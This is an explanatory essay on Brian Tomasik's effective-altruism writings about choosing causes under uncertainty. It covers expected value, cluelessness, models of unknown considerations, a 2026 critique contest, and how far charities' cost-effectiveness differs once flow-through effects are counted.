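# Brian Tomasik's essays on choosing causes and comparing charities under uncertainty

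## Who Tomasik is and what the essays set out to answer

Brian Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering in people, animals and any minds that may exist later. Between 2013 and 2015 he published three connected essays about how donors cannot foresee most of what their gifts will eventually cause, some of which may be harmful. The essays belong to the early literature of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out where money and effort do the most good. They deal with applied ethics and decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain).

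Tomasik first posted his essays online in June 2006, while he was a student at Swarthmore College, and two years later named the collection Essays on Reducing Suffering, the name it still has. His biography on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says he was also an active contributor to Felicifia, an internet forum for utilitarians, for most of its history. From 2009 to 2013 he worked at Microsoft, where he recalls improving the relevance of Bing's search results. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he helped to found that institute, a think tank for research on future suffering, in July 2013 and left Microsoft in October to do research. The first of the three essays, *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, is dated 28 October 2013. The institute took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, in March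 2020, and Tomasik still advises it.

Tomasik writes from what he calls a suffering-focused perspective, which puts preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, before creating happiness. In Reducing Suffering's *History of this website*, he says he disagrees in many ways with conventional utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. His values lead to some of the essays' odder examples. By his reasoning, saving a human life also increases demand for meat and reduces some of the wild land where small animals live short, painful lives, so whether the net effect is good depends on facts that few donors look up. Readers who reject his values but judge actions by their total consequences face the same problem, because they also have to address consequences nobody can see.

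### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Tomasik (2007), in *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, explains the idea with kittens stuck in trees, assuming that saving n kittens is n times as good as saving one. A rescuer can either save one kitten for certain, which has an expected value of 1 × 1 = 1, or take a 50% chance of saving three and a 50% chance of saving none, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Under standard decision theory, the rescuer should choose the gamble because its expected value is higher. But the gamble saves no kittens half the time, and one can reasonably ask why an average should matter to someone who acts only once.

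Tomasik offers two arguments. One is from the kittens' point of view. If there are three kittens and the safe plan rescues one at random, each has a one-in-three chance of rescue under that plan and a one-in-two chance under the gamble. This holds generally. Suppose N individuals need help and a random T of them will get it. Any one individual's chance is the sum, over every possible number t, of the probability that t are helped times t/N, which equals the expected value of T divided by N. Raising the expected number helped therefore raises everyone's odds, however widely the results might vary, and individuals who cared only about their own odds would all vote for it. The argument requires the benefits to be equal, because a one-in-two chance of avoiding a cold is not better than a one-in-three chance of avoiding malaria.

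His other argument rests on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average result of independent trials approaches the expected value as the number of trials grows. Tomasik imagines an island where 20,000 people are dying of a painful disease and a medical director has $10,000 for painkillers. The director could buy a drug that always works for about 4,900 people. A cheaper drug works half the time, and the budget would buy 10,000 doses, with an expected 5,000 successes. With that many separate doses, the standard deviation is only 50, so 4,900 successes is two standard deviations below the mean, and the chance that the cheaper drug does worse than the reliable one is about 2.3%.

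That comfort depends on the doses failing independently. Suppose instead that either every dose of the cheap drug works on this disease or none does, with even odds. The expected number helped is still 5,000, and each islander still has a 25% chance of relief (against 24.5% with the safe drug), but the director now has a 50% chance of helping nobody. The voting argument still holds, but the law of large numbers no longer supports choosing the cheap drug. Gifts meant to influence the distant future look much more like this second case, since there is only one future for them to influence.

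Tomasik concedes that his two arguments leave a gap when a gamble is taken only once. In his starkest case, a person may press one of two buttons, once. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing two million people from torture, and the second spares one person for certain. The expected numbers of people spared are 2 and 1, but the choice is never repeated, so the results can't average out. Here he is willing to rest the expected-value rule on a bare intuition that an outcome's importance is proportional to its probability. His arguments give people who lack this intuition little reason to change their minds about one-off gambles at tiny odds.

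### GiveWell's objection to literal estimates

Anyone who accepts the rule still needs numbers to put into it. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published two years before Tomasik's first essay, objects to the usual way of finding them, in which donors multiply several rough guesses together and rank charities by the product. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities and recommends a few of them to donors. He points out that donors who use this method have no reason to prefer a solid estimate to a wild one. If rescuing a drowning child would ruin a $1,000 suit, and a donor has a hunch that $1,000 of medical research might save two lives, then by this method the donor should apparently let the child drown. In Karnofsky's clearest example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75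 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5.

Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one believed about actions of that kind before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the corrected figure is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. For example, if the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates an action's value at 10 with an error whose standard deviation is also 1, the corrected value is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, as large as the estimate itself, the corrected value is 10/101, or about 0.1. For an estimate X with an error of size X, the formula is X/(X² + 1), which falls towards zero as X grows beyond 1. Karnofsky applies this to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars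 and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people otherwise. Taking the estimate literally would favour paying, because some number of victims is big enough to outweigh any doubt, but after the correction a larger threat counts for less.

How much this proves depends on the prior. The formula shrinks large estimates so much because a normal distribution gives almost no probability to extreme values and because the error is assumed to grow in proportion to the claim. A prior that gave extreme values more probability would shrink large estimates less. Karnofsky admits that nobody knows whether the prior for a deworming charity should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity, or the average altruistic expenditure. He says he trusts his informal objections more than the formal model.

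The corrected figure is still an expected value, and Tomasik is closer to Karnofsky here than the title of the 2011 post might suggest. In comparing charities, Tomasik defined expected value as the estimate someone would reach after many years of studying a charity and its impacts, so he rejects the donor's first calculation as firmly as Karnofsky does. Karnofsky's correction moves an uncertain estimate towards a more ordinary value, whereas Tomasik's years of study would also bring in effects that the first calculation left out, which could raise the estimate or lower it, even below zero.

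### From 2005 to the three essays

In autumn 2005 a friend objected to utilitarianism on the ground that every action has a million consequences and nobody can assess them all. Tomasik replied that the unknown effects were as likely to be good as bad, so they cancelled out and the decision could rest on the visible ones. Late that year he came across the idea that the far future might contain astronomical numbers of beings. He was then, in his words, a "relatively simple-minded expected-value maximizer", and he quickly concluded that the far future dominated every utilitarian calculation. This was hard to reconcile with his earlier reply, which would let a donor ignore distant consequences. He later rejected that reply, using a dialogue about seat belts in which each newly noticed effect reverses the conclusion. He still leans towards the view that the far future dominates, but finds it much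 less obvious than he once did.

Most of the later argument depends on two terms. Flow-through effects are the indirect effects of a charity's work that it was not directly trying to produce, including those on the far future. For example, a charity that sets out to save lives also trains its staff for later jobs and may change what its donors care about. The sign of an action is positive if its total effect is good and negative if its total effect is bad. A donor who gets the sign wrong pays to make things worse, whereas one who misjudges only the size of an effect wastes some money.

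In the 2013 essay, Tomasik asks how anyone should choose a cause when most of the effects are hidden, and whether it is legitimate to act on the visible ones alone. He last revised it on 4 December 2015. One section, on how far charities differ, grew so long that he moved it into its own essay, "Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness". EA Forum's *Distribution of cost effectiveness* dates this second essay to 5 January 2014, with an update on 16 September 2017. In it, he asks how many times better one charity can be than another once indirect effects are counted. Finally, in *Should Altruists Focus on Reducing Short-Term or Far-Future Suffering?*, Tomasik (2015) considers whether to relieve suffering that exists now or try to steer the far future. An online bibliography dates this essay to 6 February 2015, which is consistent with its mention of a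 donation Elon Musk made in January of that year.

Tomasik edits old pages in place, so an essay's date may not apply to all of its text. The "2013" essay refers to a talk from 2014, and the second essay contains a forecast from mid-2014 next to his verdict on it from late 2017.

### Influence in both directions

On uncertainty, the clearest evidence shows Tomasik taking ideas from others. At the end of the first essay he credits Karnofsky, Jonah Sinick and Nick Beckstead, fellow writers in the movement, and in the essay itself he uses Karnofsky's phrase "broad market efficiency". He also credits a Felicifia user called Gaverick with one of his proposals, that people should get smarter before they tackle concrete problems. The term "flow-through effects" was in use before he wrote. GiveWell's *Flow-through effects*, which Karnofsky published on 15 May 2013, argued that the indirect benefits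 of a gift might exceed the direct ones. Within a day, Beckstead and the philosopher Toby Ord disputed parts of it in the comments.

By August the argument had turned to how researchers should spend their time. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the movement, transcribed a phone call of 19 August as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). Karnofsky, Beckstead, Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin and Paul Christiano took part, but Tomasik did not. One caller suggested that GiveWell stop refining its figures for how many infant deaths a mosquito net prevents and instead ask what lower infant mortality does to a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that the question was very important but feared that work on it would produce guesses he would not trust enough to act on. Tomasik's essay appeared in October, when the dispute was already some months old. He says that he found a July 2013 presentation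 by Beckstead, which contains several similar views, only after writing the essay. It is a reasonable guess that the 2011 post on expected-value estimates shaped his thinking, but his acknowledgements name Karnofsky without mentioning any particular text.

Tomasik's best-attested influence on others concerns a different subject, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The EA Forum's biography calls his *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (2006) the first explicit statement of the case, citing Kaufman's *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). But Kaufman said only that it was the oldest version he could find, and he asked readers for earlier ones. They supplied a 1996 passage in which the philosopher Peter Unger tells law professors to join corporate firms and give away most of their much higher income, and Tomasik himself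 pointed to a 2004 piece by the animal activist Jack Norris. In *History of Earning to Give II*, Kaufman concluded that Tomasik had taken the idea and "dramatically expanded" it, which fits the record better than saying he was first. Tomasik says he reached the argument himself after reading Norris and Peter Singer, but that many people seem to have reached it independently, and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours brought it to a wide audience from 2011. The name also came from Tomasik, who suggested it in 2012 when Kaufman was looking for something clearer than "professional philanthropy".

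There is less documentation of how readers received the three essays on uncertainty. Within weeks of the second essay, Philosophy for Programmers' *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) responded with a counter-model, and its writer called the post "obviously inspired by Brian". The EA Forum's editors later republished Tomasik's essay as a classic, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *Variation in cost effectiveness* recommends it as further reading. Tobias Baumann, who also writes on reducing future suffering, presented *Should Altruists Prioritize the Far Future?* (2017) as a supplement to the third essay, told readers to start with Tomasik's, and agreed with most of it. These documents show that people in the movement read the essays and argued with them. None records a donor who moved money or an organisation that changed its plans as a result, and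 any larger claim about the essays' effect on early effective altruism is supposition.

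## Whether effects we cannot see can be ignored

Tomasik argues against his 2005 reply in an invented conversation in which his 2013 self questions his younger self about seat belts. The younger man says that safer seat belts are good on balance because they prevent injuries and their other effects cancel out. The older man points out that people who survive crashes go on eating, and that a person eats over a thousand chickens in a lifetime and about ten times as many fish. The younger man then concludes that seat belts are bad and that everything else cancels out. But safer cars encourage driving, which leads to more parking lots, and paved land no longer supports the wild animals whose suffering concerns Tomasik, so seat belts seem good again. Then the older man mentions greenhouse gases. A warmer climate could destabilize world politics and make compromise harder in the far future, where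 so much is at stake that this effect might outweigh all the others. Seat belts now look bad, until he adds that people who see fewer early deaths may feel safer and think further ahead. The conversation ends there without a verdict.

The younger man always adds up the effects he knows of and counts the rest as zero, so his answer depends on how long the two have been talking. Using a single measure doesn't solve this problem. Tomasik imagines a pope deciding whether to relax the Catholic ban on birth control who cares only about quality-adjusted life years, a unit that combines the length and quality of life. Relaxing the ban prevents HIV infections but also means fewer births, and so fewer years lived. A smaller population eats fewer farmed animals, whose years count as negative, but leaves more land to wild animals, which suffer too. Women with access to birth control might also make society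 more peaceful for a very long time.

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that, once noticed, would reverse or greatly change the verdict on an action. Coming across one is not a sign of bad reasoning, because an estimate should change when new information comes in. The younger man's mistake is that he still values everything he hasn't thought of at exactly zero, even after watching his answer reverse three times.

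Later writers call his predicament cluelessness: he has no justified view on which of two actions has better consequences overall. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Cluelessness* (2026), traces it to unawareness, since the person deciding has not thought of some possible consequences and has thought of others only in outline. He grants that nobody knows which way the unseen effects point, but denies that they therefore balance. Learning of one unexpected harm should change what a person expects of the effects still unseen, and there is no reason the arguments for more and less pessimism should be exactly equal in strength.

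It is reasonable to assume that some unseen effects cancel out. A driver who leaves home a minute late alters the traffic, and perhaps who meets whom, but has no more reason to expect good than harm from this. In the 2021 version of *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill call this simple cluelessness and treat it separately from other worries, including unawareness. Extra meat-eating and extra emissions are different because there is a definite reason to expect each.

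Greaves and MacAskill (2025) think people can also use expected values when they are unaware of some possible outcomes. In their view, someone who has overlooked a possibility is in much the same position as someone who lacks a piece of information. Filling either gap might change the decision, but the rational choice depends only on what the person has to go on now. DiGiovanni answers that an uncertain person can specify the outcomes and trade them off, whereas nobody can weigh an outcome they have not conceived of. An expected value then needs a figure for "everything else", and he thinks any particular figure would be arbitrary. The analogy with missing information does show that a decision can be rational even if learning more would change it, but it doesn't justify a figure for the overlooked outcomes, including the disputed figure of zero.

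### Robust causes and wiser successors

If a donor can't decide based on the visible effects, they need another way to choose. Tomasik proposes cause robustness, which means preferring work that should have broadly good effects across many scenarios. He lists cooperation, democracy, philosophical reflection, and institutions that help people reach compromises that benefit everyone. He also includes work that supports these things, such as advising altruists on their careers.

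Often this means leaving the hard questions to future people. Discoveries in physics, neuroscience or ethics could overturn what donors now believe, and Tomasik compares acting on present knowledge alone to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have answered that, but he could have encouraged more people to think about intellectual questions. Tomasik expects future people to be intelligent, but he worries more that they may not care about what we care about. He therefore wants the present generation to pass on its values in broad outline without fixing them for ever. Donors can also do this through concrete work, such as research on wild-animal suffering, which might make people hesitate before taking wildlife to other planets.

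To support the strategy, Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to help people centuries later. The altruist knows almost nothing of modern economics, game theory or biology, and would almost certainly pick the wrong specific problem to work on. But he might have guessed that peace, reflection, good institutions and wisdom would matter, and Tomasik thinks promoting them may have been close to the best thing he could do. Beckstead had used a similar case, about someone in 1500 who wants to help humanity build telephones.

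The example is open to doubt. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and missed the value of science altogether. Such people could well have thought they were promoting wisdom. Whether the programme of 1800 succeeded also depends on which effects one counts. Better institutions helped to make people richer and more numerous, and this was followed by factory farming, which is an enormous harm by Tomasik's own values.

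DiGiovanni accepts that the last two centuries provide some evidence, but he thinks it is weak. Peace and reflection helped people on Earth through familiar social and economic forces, while the total effect on all sentient beings may depend on things with no precedent, such as who settles space. DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) presents a model in which weak evidence may be no better than none. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability assignments and counts one action as better than another only if it has higher expected value under every assignment. Suppose a project does 10 units of good in one scenario and 10 of harm in another, and the evidence allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 for the good one. The project's expected value then ranges from −6 to 6, so it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. A small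 extra reason in its favour, worth 1 unit, shifts the range to −5 to 7, which still doesn't make the project better than doing nothing.

He also doubts that we can tell whether strengthening successors does more good than harm. The strategy works only if it is good for people with our values to have more influence, and if our efforts give them that influence without doing greater harm elsewhere. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, which seemed a robust way to promote wisdom, may have encouraged people to found the companies that now build it. Even saving money for later has side effects, since others may copy the saver and miss an opportunity that won't return. Tomasik could answer that these side effects are small compared with the gain from better-informed decisions. That may be true, but to argue it he would have to estimate the kind of long-run effects he hoped to leave to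 others.

### Growth, technology and the limits of robustness

Tomasik leaves economic growth and technology off his list, although most people would include them. He thinks faster technology brings dangers sooner as well as benefits. In his view, utilitarians who worry mainly about suffering and those who hope mainly for happiness both have reason to doubt that the net result is good. He makes an exception for technologies that advance wisdom faster than power.

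Beckstead disagrees. In his July 2013 presentation, he proposed four robustly good goals: better coordination between people, greater capability, better motives and more information. Tomasik accepts coordination and motives, but he is less certain about information and more doubtful still about capability, because both help people create risks as well as guard against them. Beckstead admitted that broad improvements strengthen bad projects too, but argued that faster technology also means faster countermeasures. He also quoted the economist Benjamin Friedman on how rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant and democratic. Tomasik agrees that growth has this effect, but thinks nobody has shown that these gains outpace the risks growth also accelerates. From Carl Shulman's longer list of proxies for long-run effects, he keeps education for wisdom, international peace and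 the quality of institutions. He thinks it is unclear whether growth, population, technology and education in general are good or bad in the long run.

So two people who had thought hard about the question disagreed about two of the four items. This is awkward for Tomasik given Jim Buhler's objection, in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2025), that doing good across many scenarios we can think of is very different from doing good in scenarios we haven't thought of. The next crucial consideration could also reverse a judgment that some cause is robust. Tomasik's argument against growth, for instance, also works against cooperation, because a more cooperative civilisation would probably be better at settling other planets and so at spreading the wild-animal suffering he wants to prevent.

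Tomasik discusses a version of this worry. Negative utilitarians, who share his focus on suffering, may fear that a wiser majority would fill space with life and therefore with suffering. He replies that wiser people would be more likely to feel some sympathy for the minority's view. Even if they didn't, they would see the advantage of compromise and make concessions, much as a democracy usually serves all its members better than a randomly chosen dictator. But the majority would gain from compromise only if the minority had something it wanted, which may not be the case. Tomasik admits that his conclusion is weaker for people with unusual values.

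He also answers the charge that robustness is only risk aversion. Someone who just wanted to be sure of doing good, he says, could play chess with the residents of an old people's home, which is kind and carries almost no risk but doesn't have the highest expected value. He favours robust causes because he thinks a typical concrete gamble on the far future is about as likely to do harm as good, so its expected value is close to zero. This reply is in tension with the seat-belt dialogue. The expected value is near zero only if the harms and benefits match in size as well as in likelihood, and he refused to assume much the same balance in the dialogue.

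### Modelling unknown unknowns

Tomasik tries to deal with the problem most directly in a model of unknown unknowns, the relevant considerations that someone making a decision has not yet thought of. He suggests estimating them from the considerations already found. In his example, a boy named Andrew sees people with needles in their arms at a blood drive and decides he wouldn't like to take part. Tomasik scores this verdict at −1, then scores what Andrew learns over the following years, with positive numbers in favour of giving blood.

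| What Andrew learns | Score | Running total | Does he give blood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict: he dislikes the needles | −1 | −1 | No |
| Donated blood saves lives | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| As a new deep ecologist, he thinks the people saved do more harm to nature than their lives are worth | −5 | −3 | No |
| Human activity also kills individual wild animals | −2 | −5 | No |
| Wild animals suffer anyway, and more humans mean fewer of them | 10 | 5 | Yes |
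| Giving blood takes up useful time | −1 | 4 | Yes |

The verdict changes three times. Andrew then treats the five discoveries as random draws from one distribution to predict what later ones will be like. Their mean is 1, which is weak evidence that future discoveries will favour giving blood. But the standard error, a measure of how far the average of so few draws is likely to be from the true mean, is 2.6. A 95% interval for the true mean would run from about −6 to 8, so Andrew can infer very little. With 100 discoveries and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.6. His total is now 4, so even if he knew the mean exactly, a single discovery below −4 would reverse his decision, and one of his five was that large.

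The method does better when the known considerations nearly all point the same way. Tomasik's example is starting fights with strangers in the street. Almost every argument anyone can think of counts against it, so the arguments nobody has thought of probably do too.

Tomasik lists several weaknesses of the model. Nobody knows how many discoveries remain, and they may not come from one fixed distribution. Later ones might be larger, because each has to undo more of what came before. The division into separate discoveries is also arbitrary. Andrew could split the 10 for wild animals into 2 for vertebrates and 8 for invertebrates. The mean would stay positive, but the standard error would fall from 2.6 to about 1.9, so he would look better informed without having learned anything.

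Magnus Vinding, another writer on reducing suffering, described a deeper difficulty to Tomasik, which is that almost our whole worldview and value system could change, through discoveries that depend on one another in ways that would be very hard to model. Andrew's case already has this problem. When he became a deep ecologist, he changed how much a human life counted, so the −5 partly revises the earlier 3.

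DiGiovanni objects to drawing conclusions about unknown considerations from known ones. People notice what suits their interests, what their friends discuss and what they happen to read, and a bias towards action may make arguments for intervening come to mind more easily. Andrew's discoveries owe a good deal to deep ecology and Peter Singer, and he would have arrived at different numbers if he had read other things. If the sample is biased, collecting more considerations in the same way only makes a person more confident in the wrong mean, so it doesn't justify Tomasik's inference that someone who has examined more considerations can be more confident about the rest.

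### A bound on the chance of reversal

Ben West is more hopeful. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), he thinks much unawareness comes from not having worked out what follows from things we already know. Someone may know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie, without having put the two facts together. Hearing the conclusion may change their mind about campaigns against beef, even though it gives them no new fact about the world.

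Let v be a person's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the total squared change they expect in that estimate if they go on thinking. West assumes that rational people can't predict the direction of their own future changes of mind, since they should already have made any change they could foresee. A standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that unlimited reflection would reverse the ranking:

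P(flip) ≤ 1 / [1 + (|v|/√R)²]

In Andrew's case, v is his total of 4. If he expects five more discoveries of the same sizes as the last five, R is 9 + 25 + 4 + 100 + 1 = 139, and the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 16/139), or about 90%, which gives him little reason to act. If he expects only minor changes, with R = 4, the limit falls to 1/(1 + 16/4), or 20%. It falls below 5% only if R is less than about 0.84.

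The answer therefore depends on R, which West expects to shrink because people tend to find the largest considerations first. Someone choosing between two research projects thinks early on about how useful the results would be, and only much later about which project a friend would find cooler. The friend might turn out to matter most, say by becoming an influential politician, but West claims only that people can predict what will matter in their own judgment. In Tomasik's examples, the largest considerations come later. Andrew's largest discovery is his fourth, and in the seat-belt dialogue the effect that might outweigh the rest comes after three smaller ones. Because these cases are invented, they show that large considerations can come late, but not how often they do. West thinks that in real cases, people who deliberate at length rarely miss a decisive consideration they had the facts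 to work out. In West's experience, the most compelling reversals came from facts that nobody had at the time, which the bound doesn't cover.

West supports the argument with the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing and stops sooner when the move stays the same. In the comments, Pedro Afonso objected that such engines owe their success to training on huge numbers of games and can fail badly in positions unlike any in their training. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but conceded that this guarantee does not cover the estimate of R. West also accepts that R may be large, as it is for a person who discovers a drastic new consideration every day, and that the inequality then sets no useful limit on how wrong the person is.

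### The 2026 competition

West was writing for a contest that invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collects selected entries and discussion from 17 to 23 August. Pandori (2026) submitted *The Learning Trap*, which the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote in full, including the simulations. It argues for exploring an unfamiliar field because people discover considerations by acting. In one model, staying out of the field is worth 1 unit a step. An explorer gains 2 units a step if the field is favourable, but loses 50 units once and then retreats if it is harmful. Over 500 steps, exploring has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a favourable field exceeds 9%, so even someone who could only place that chance between 15% and 90% should explore. Over 100 steps the threshold is 34%, and the same person could not decide. DiGiovanni replied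 that nobody knows how many steps there will be, and that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine whether the overall effect is good or bad.

The contest drew 76 essays, according to Aldred's *Results* (2026). The first prize, $2,500, went to an essay that accepts DiGiovanni's sets of probabilities but argues that they still rule out many actions. If an action is not the best on any assignment in the set, some random mixture of other actions does better on all of them. One judge replied that an action can be uniquely best on one assignment and terrible on another, so being best on one is a weak reason to choose it. Vinding shared second place for an essay proposing that preferences come in degrees, so that one assignment favouring the other action would weaken a preference without eliminating it. The other runner-up defended a form of bracketing,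 which means deciding by the effects one is not clueless about. West received an honourable mention for contributions to the discussion.

The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, reserved for an outstanding answer, because no entry had significantly changed their minds. That prize is still open. The panel was not neutral, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credits another, Jesse Clifton, with key points in his argument. The third, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, had no part in the argument.

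## How much charities differ once indirect effects are counted

Tomasik (2014) argues in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* that charities differ much less in the good they do per dollar once indirect effects are counted. He suspects that many differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and that the factor within a single field is probably below about 5. By contrast, people in effective altruism have often told donors that the best charities do thousands of times more good per dollar than others.

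Tomasik's claim is about the effect of an extra donation, so some work could still be thousands of times more valuable than most if somebody else would pay for it anyway. The claim is also about expected value as judged after years of study. If charities bought lottery tickets, the winner would do vastly more good than the losers, but nobody could have picked it beforehand. Tomasik compares every use of money with burning it, and the claim covers roughly the better half of registered American charities.

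Tomasik also compares only the size of effects, not whether they are good or bad. By this measure, a charity that does 5 units of harm and one that does 400 units of good differ by a factor of only 80. One commenter replied that such charities intuitively seemed vastly different, and Tomasik agreed that the difference was big. He wanted to tone down the talk of "thousands of times", but he still thinks it is worth spending a lot of effort to find good charities.

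### Why Tomasik expects smaller gaps

Most charities have many flow-through effects. Even if one health charity is ten times better than another at saving lives, it is unlikely to be ten times better at everything else it does, such as training staff and contributing to research. Suppose charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The ratio of their totals is then

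(1000 + 10 + 40 − 20) / (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 1030 / 7 ≈ 147

A's total has hardly changed. The ratio falls because B's side effects add up to 6, six times its main effect. If B's last score were −7, its side effects would cancel out, its total would be 1, and the ratio would be 1,030. So the example works only if B's side effects are large and don't nearly cancel. Tomasik thinks such close cancellation is unlikely.

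Donations are also replaceable. An excellent charity should be able to attract other donors, so a gift to it may pay for something they would have funded anyway. Tomasik compares this to looking for undervalued shares, which stop being bargains once other investors notice them. He admits that charity markets are much less efficient than financial ones, especially when donors want different things. Benjamin Todd's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) gives examples on both sides. Childhood vaccination was among the best investments in the early data, and large funders have since taken up almost all of those opportunities. But GiveWell was still recommending the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, more than ten years after evaluators first identified it.

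People and ideas also move between causes. If 5% of the people who join a useless cause go on to a valuable one, then recruiting for the useless cause is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the valuable one. People can also move the other way, but Tomasik doubts that the two flows cancel exactly. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining effective altruism. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future. Far more than 5% had switched, but effective altruism encourages its members to compare causes. Donors to an orchestra may be much less likely to switch.

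Tomasik's hardest case is Homeopaths Without Borders, whose remedies have no medical effect, so it might seem to have no impact at all. He supposes that 5% of the money it raises would otherwise have gone to charities like Oxfam, that it spends a fraction f of every donation on fundraising, and that each dollar of fundraising brings in 1/f dollars. A gift of D dollars then pays for fD of fundraising, which brings in another D, 5% of which would otherwise have gone to charities like Oxfam. Counting only this effect, the gift does harm equal to 5% of the good that the same gift to Oxfam would do.

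The assumption about fundraising is strong. If it held literally, the new D would raise another D the next year, and the harm would continue forever. Tomasik accepts that extra fundraising may bring in less. He also says the effect could be positive if the charity attracts believers in homeopathy who later give up the belief but stay in international health. The example makes an impact of exactly zero hard to believe, but he chose the 5% figure for illustration.

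Tomasik also argues that a promising new idea is probably less valuable than it looks. It may have a flaw that its inventor hasn't noticed. If it doesn't, it was probably one of the easier ideas to have, and someone else would have had it later. He applies similar caution to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge donations to effective charities. The organisation estimated that it would generate about $60 for top charities for every dollar it spent. Tomasik used less optimistic figures and got about $20. Even so, he doubts that a good organisation of this type is more than about 5 times as cost-effective as a good charity in the cause it supports. He based the 5 on his suspicion of high multipliers, the likelihood that other donors would step in, and how easy it is to think of a giving pledge, rather than on a calculation.

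Tomasik's most speculative argument is that if many future people make decisions in much the same way as a present donor, the donor's choice may imply something about theirs. He imagines a project to relieve suffering now which, through what it implies about the decisions of 10⁴⁰ future people, reduces total suffering ten times as much as a project aimed directly at the far future. He calls the example unrealistic and says the implications might be bad. The argument also requires a decision theory that counts what a choice implies as well as what it causes, and many philosophers reject such theories.

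### Whether indirect effects grow with direct ones

Karnofsky had made a related argument in GiveWell's 2013 post on flow-through effects. People who receive help become better able to help others, so progress on one problem can lead to progress on many. A donor who cared only about women's education might conceivably do best by paying for mosquito nets. A strong project on a lesser problem can therefore be a better choice than a weak project on the most important one.

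Beckstead objected in the comments that indirect effects may be proportional to direct ones. If solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, he would expect its indirect effects to be ten times larger too. In Tomasik's example, B's indirect effects were six times its direct effect. If the same were true of A, the ratio would be (1000 + 6000)/(1 + 6) = 1,000, the same as for direct effects alone. Indirect effects change the comparison only if some charities produce more of them for each unit of direct good.

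Karnofsky replied with an example in which a donor has a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. If only direct effects count, X is worth 100 expected lives and Y is worth 1,000. But each person saved has a 1% chance of going on to attempt the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as the donor. Karnofsky concluded that including these indirect effects makes X about ten times better than Y.

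His numbers don't support this. If the donor solves X, about 10 of the 1,000 survivors will attempt Y, and together they have about a 1% chance of saving a million people, which is worth 10,000 expected lives. But the donor has only a 10% chance of solving X, so this adds 1,000 expected lives to the 100 from X itself. The total for X is 1,100, against about 1,000 for Y. Karnofsky seems to have left out the 10%. In the corrected example, indirect effects still close a tenfold gap.

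Beckstead thought the result depended on the unusual assumption that a few people might solve Y outright even though it is a thousand times larger than X. He later decided that the example could apply where success is all-or-nothing and would change the world, and Karnofsky agreed that it applied only in such cases. Ord instead doubted the size of aid's indirect economic benefits, which he thought could be real but tiny compared with the direct ones.

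Still, Beckstead agreed that many causes look more comparable once one counts flow-through effects, partly because the people who contribute most to society are often the hardest to help. Tomasik makes a similar point about health care. The direct benefits per dollar may be over 100 times greater in poor countries, but people in rich countries have more influence on the world's economy and culture, so helping one of them has larger side effects, whether good or bad.

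West argued the other side in 2014 on the blog Philosophy for Programmers. West's simulation gives each charity ten qualities, each a random number from 0 to 10. Adding the numbers puts most charities close to 50, while multiplying them gives results that differ by many orders of magnitude. West then supposes that a charity's impact is its direct effect multiplied by a flow-through factor. A 1,000-fold gap in expected direct effects would then mean a 1,000-fold gap in expected impact, as long as the factor has the same average for both charities and is independent of the direct effect.

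Tomasik replied that talents within a charity may multiply together, but its effects on the world mostly add together because they are small. Suppose the goodness of the world is the level of peace, P, times the level of philosophical progress, Q. A charity that raises them by small amounts p and q increases the product by pQ + qP + pq, and pq is negligible. West answered that handing out twice as many nets should still double the extra schooling that results. Tomasik pointed out that staff training, research and publicity don't differ a thousandfold between health charities.

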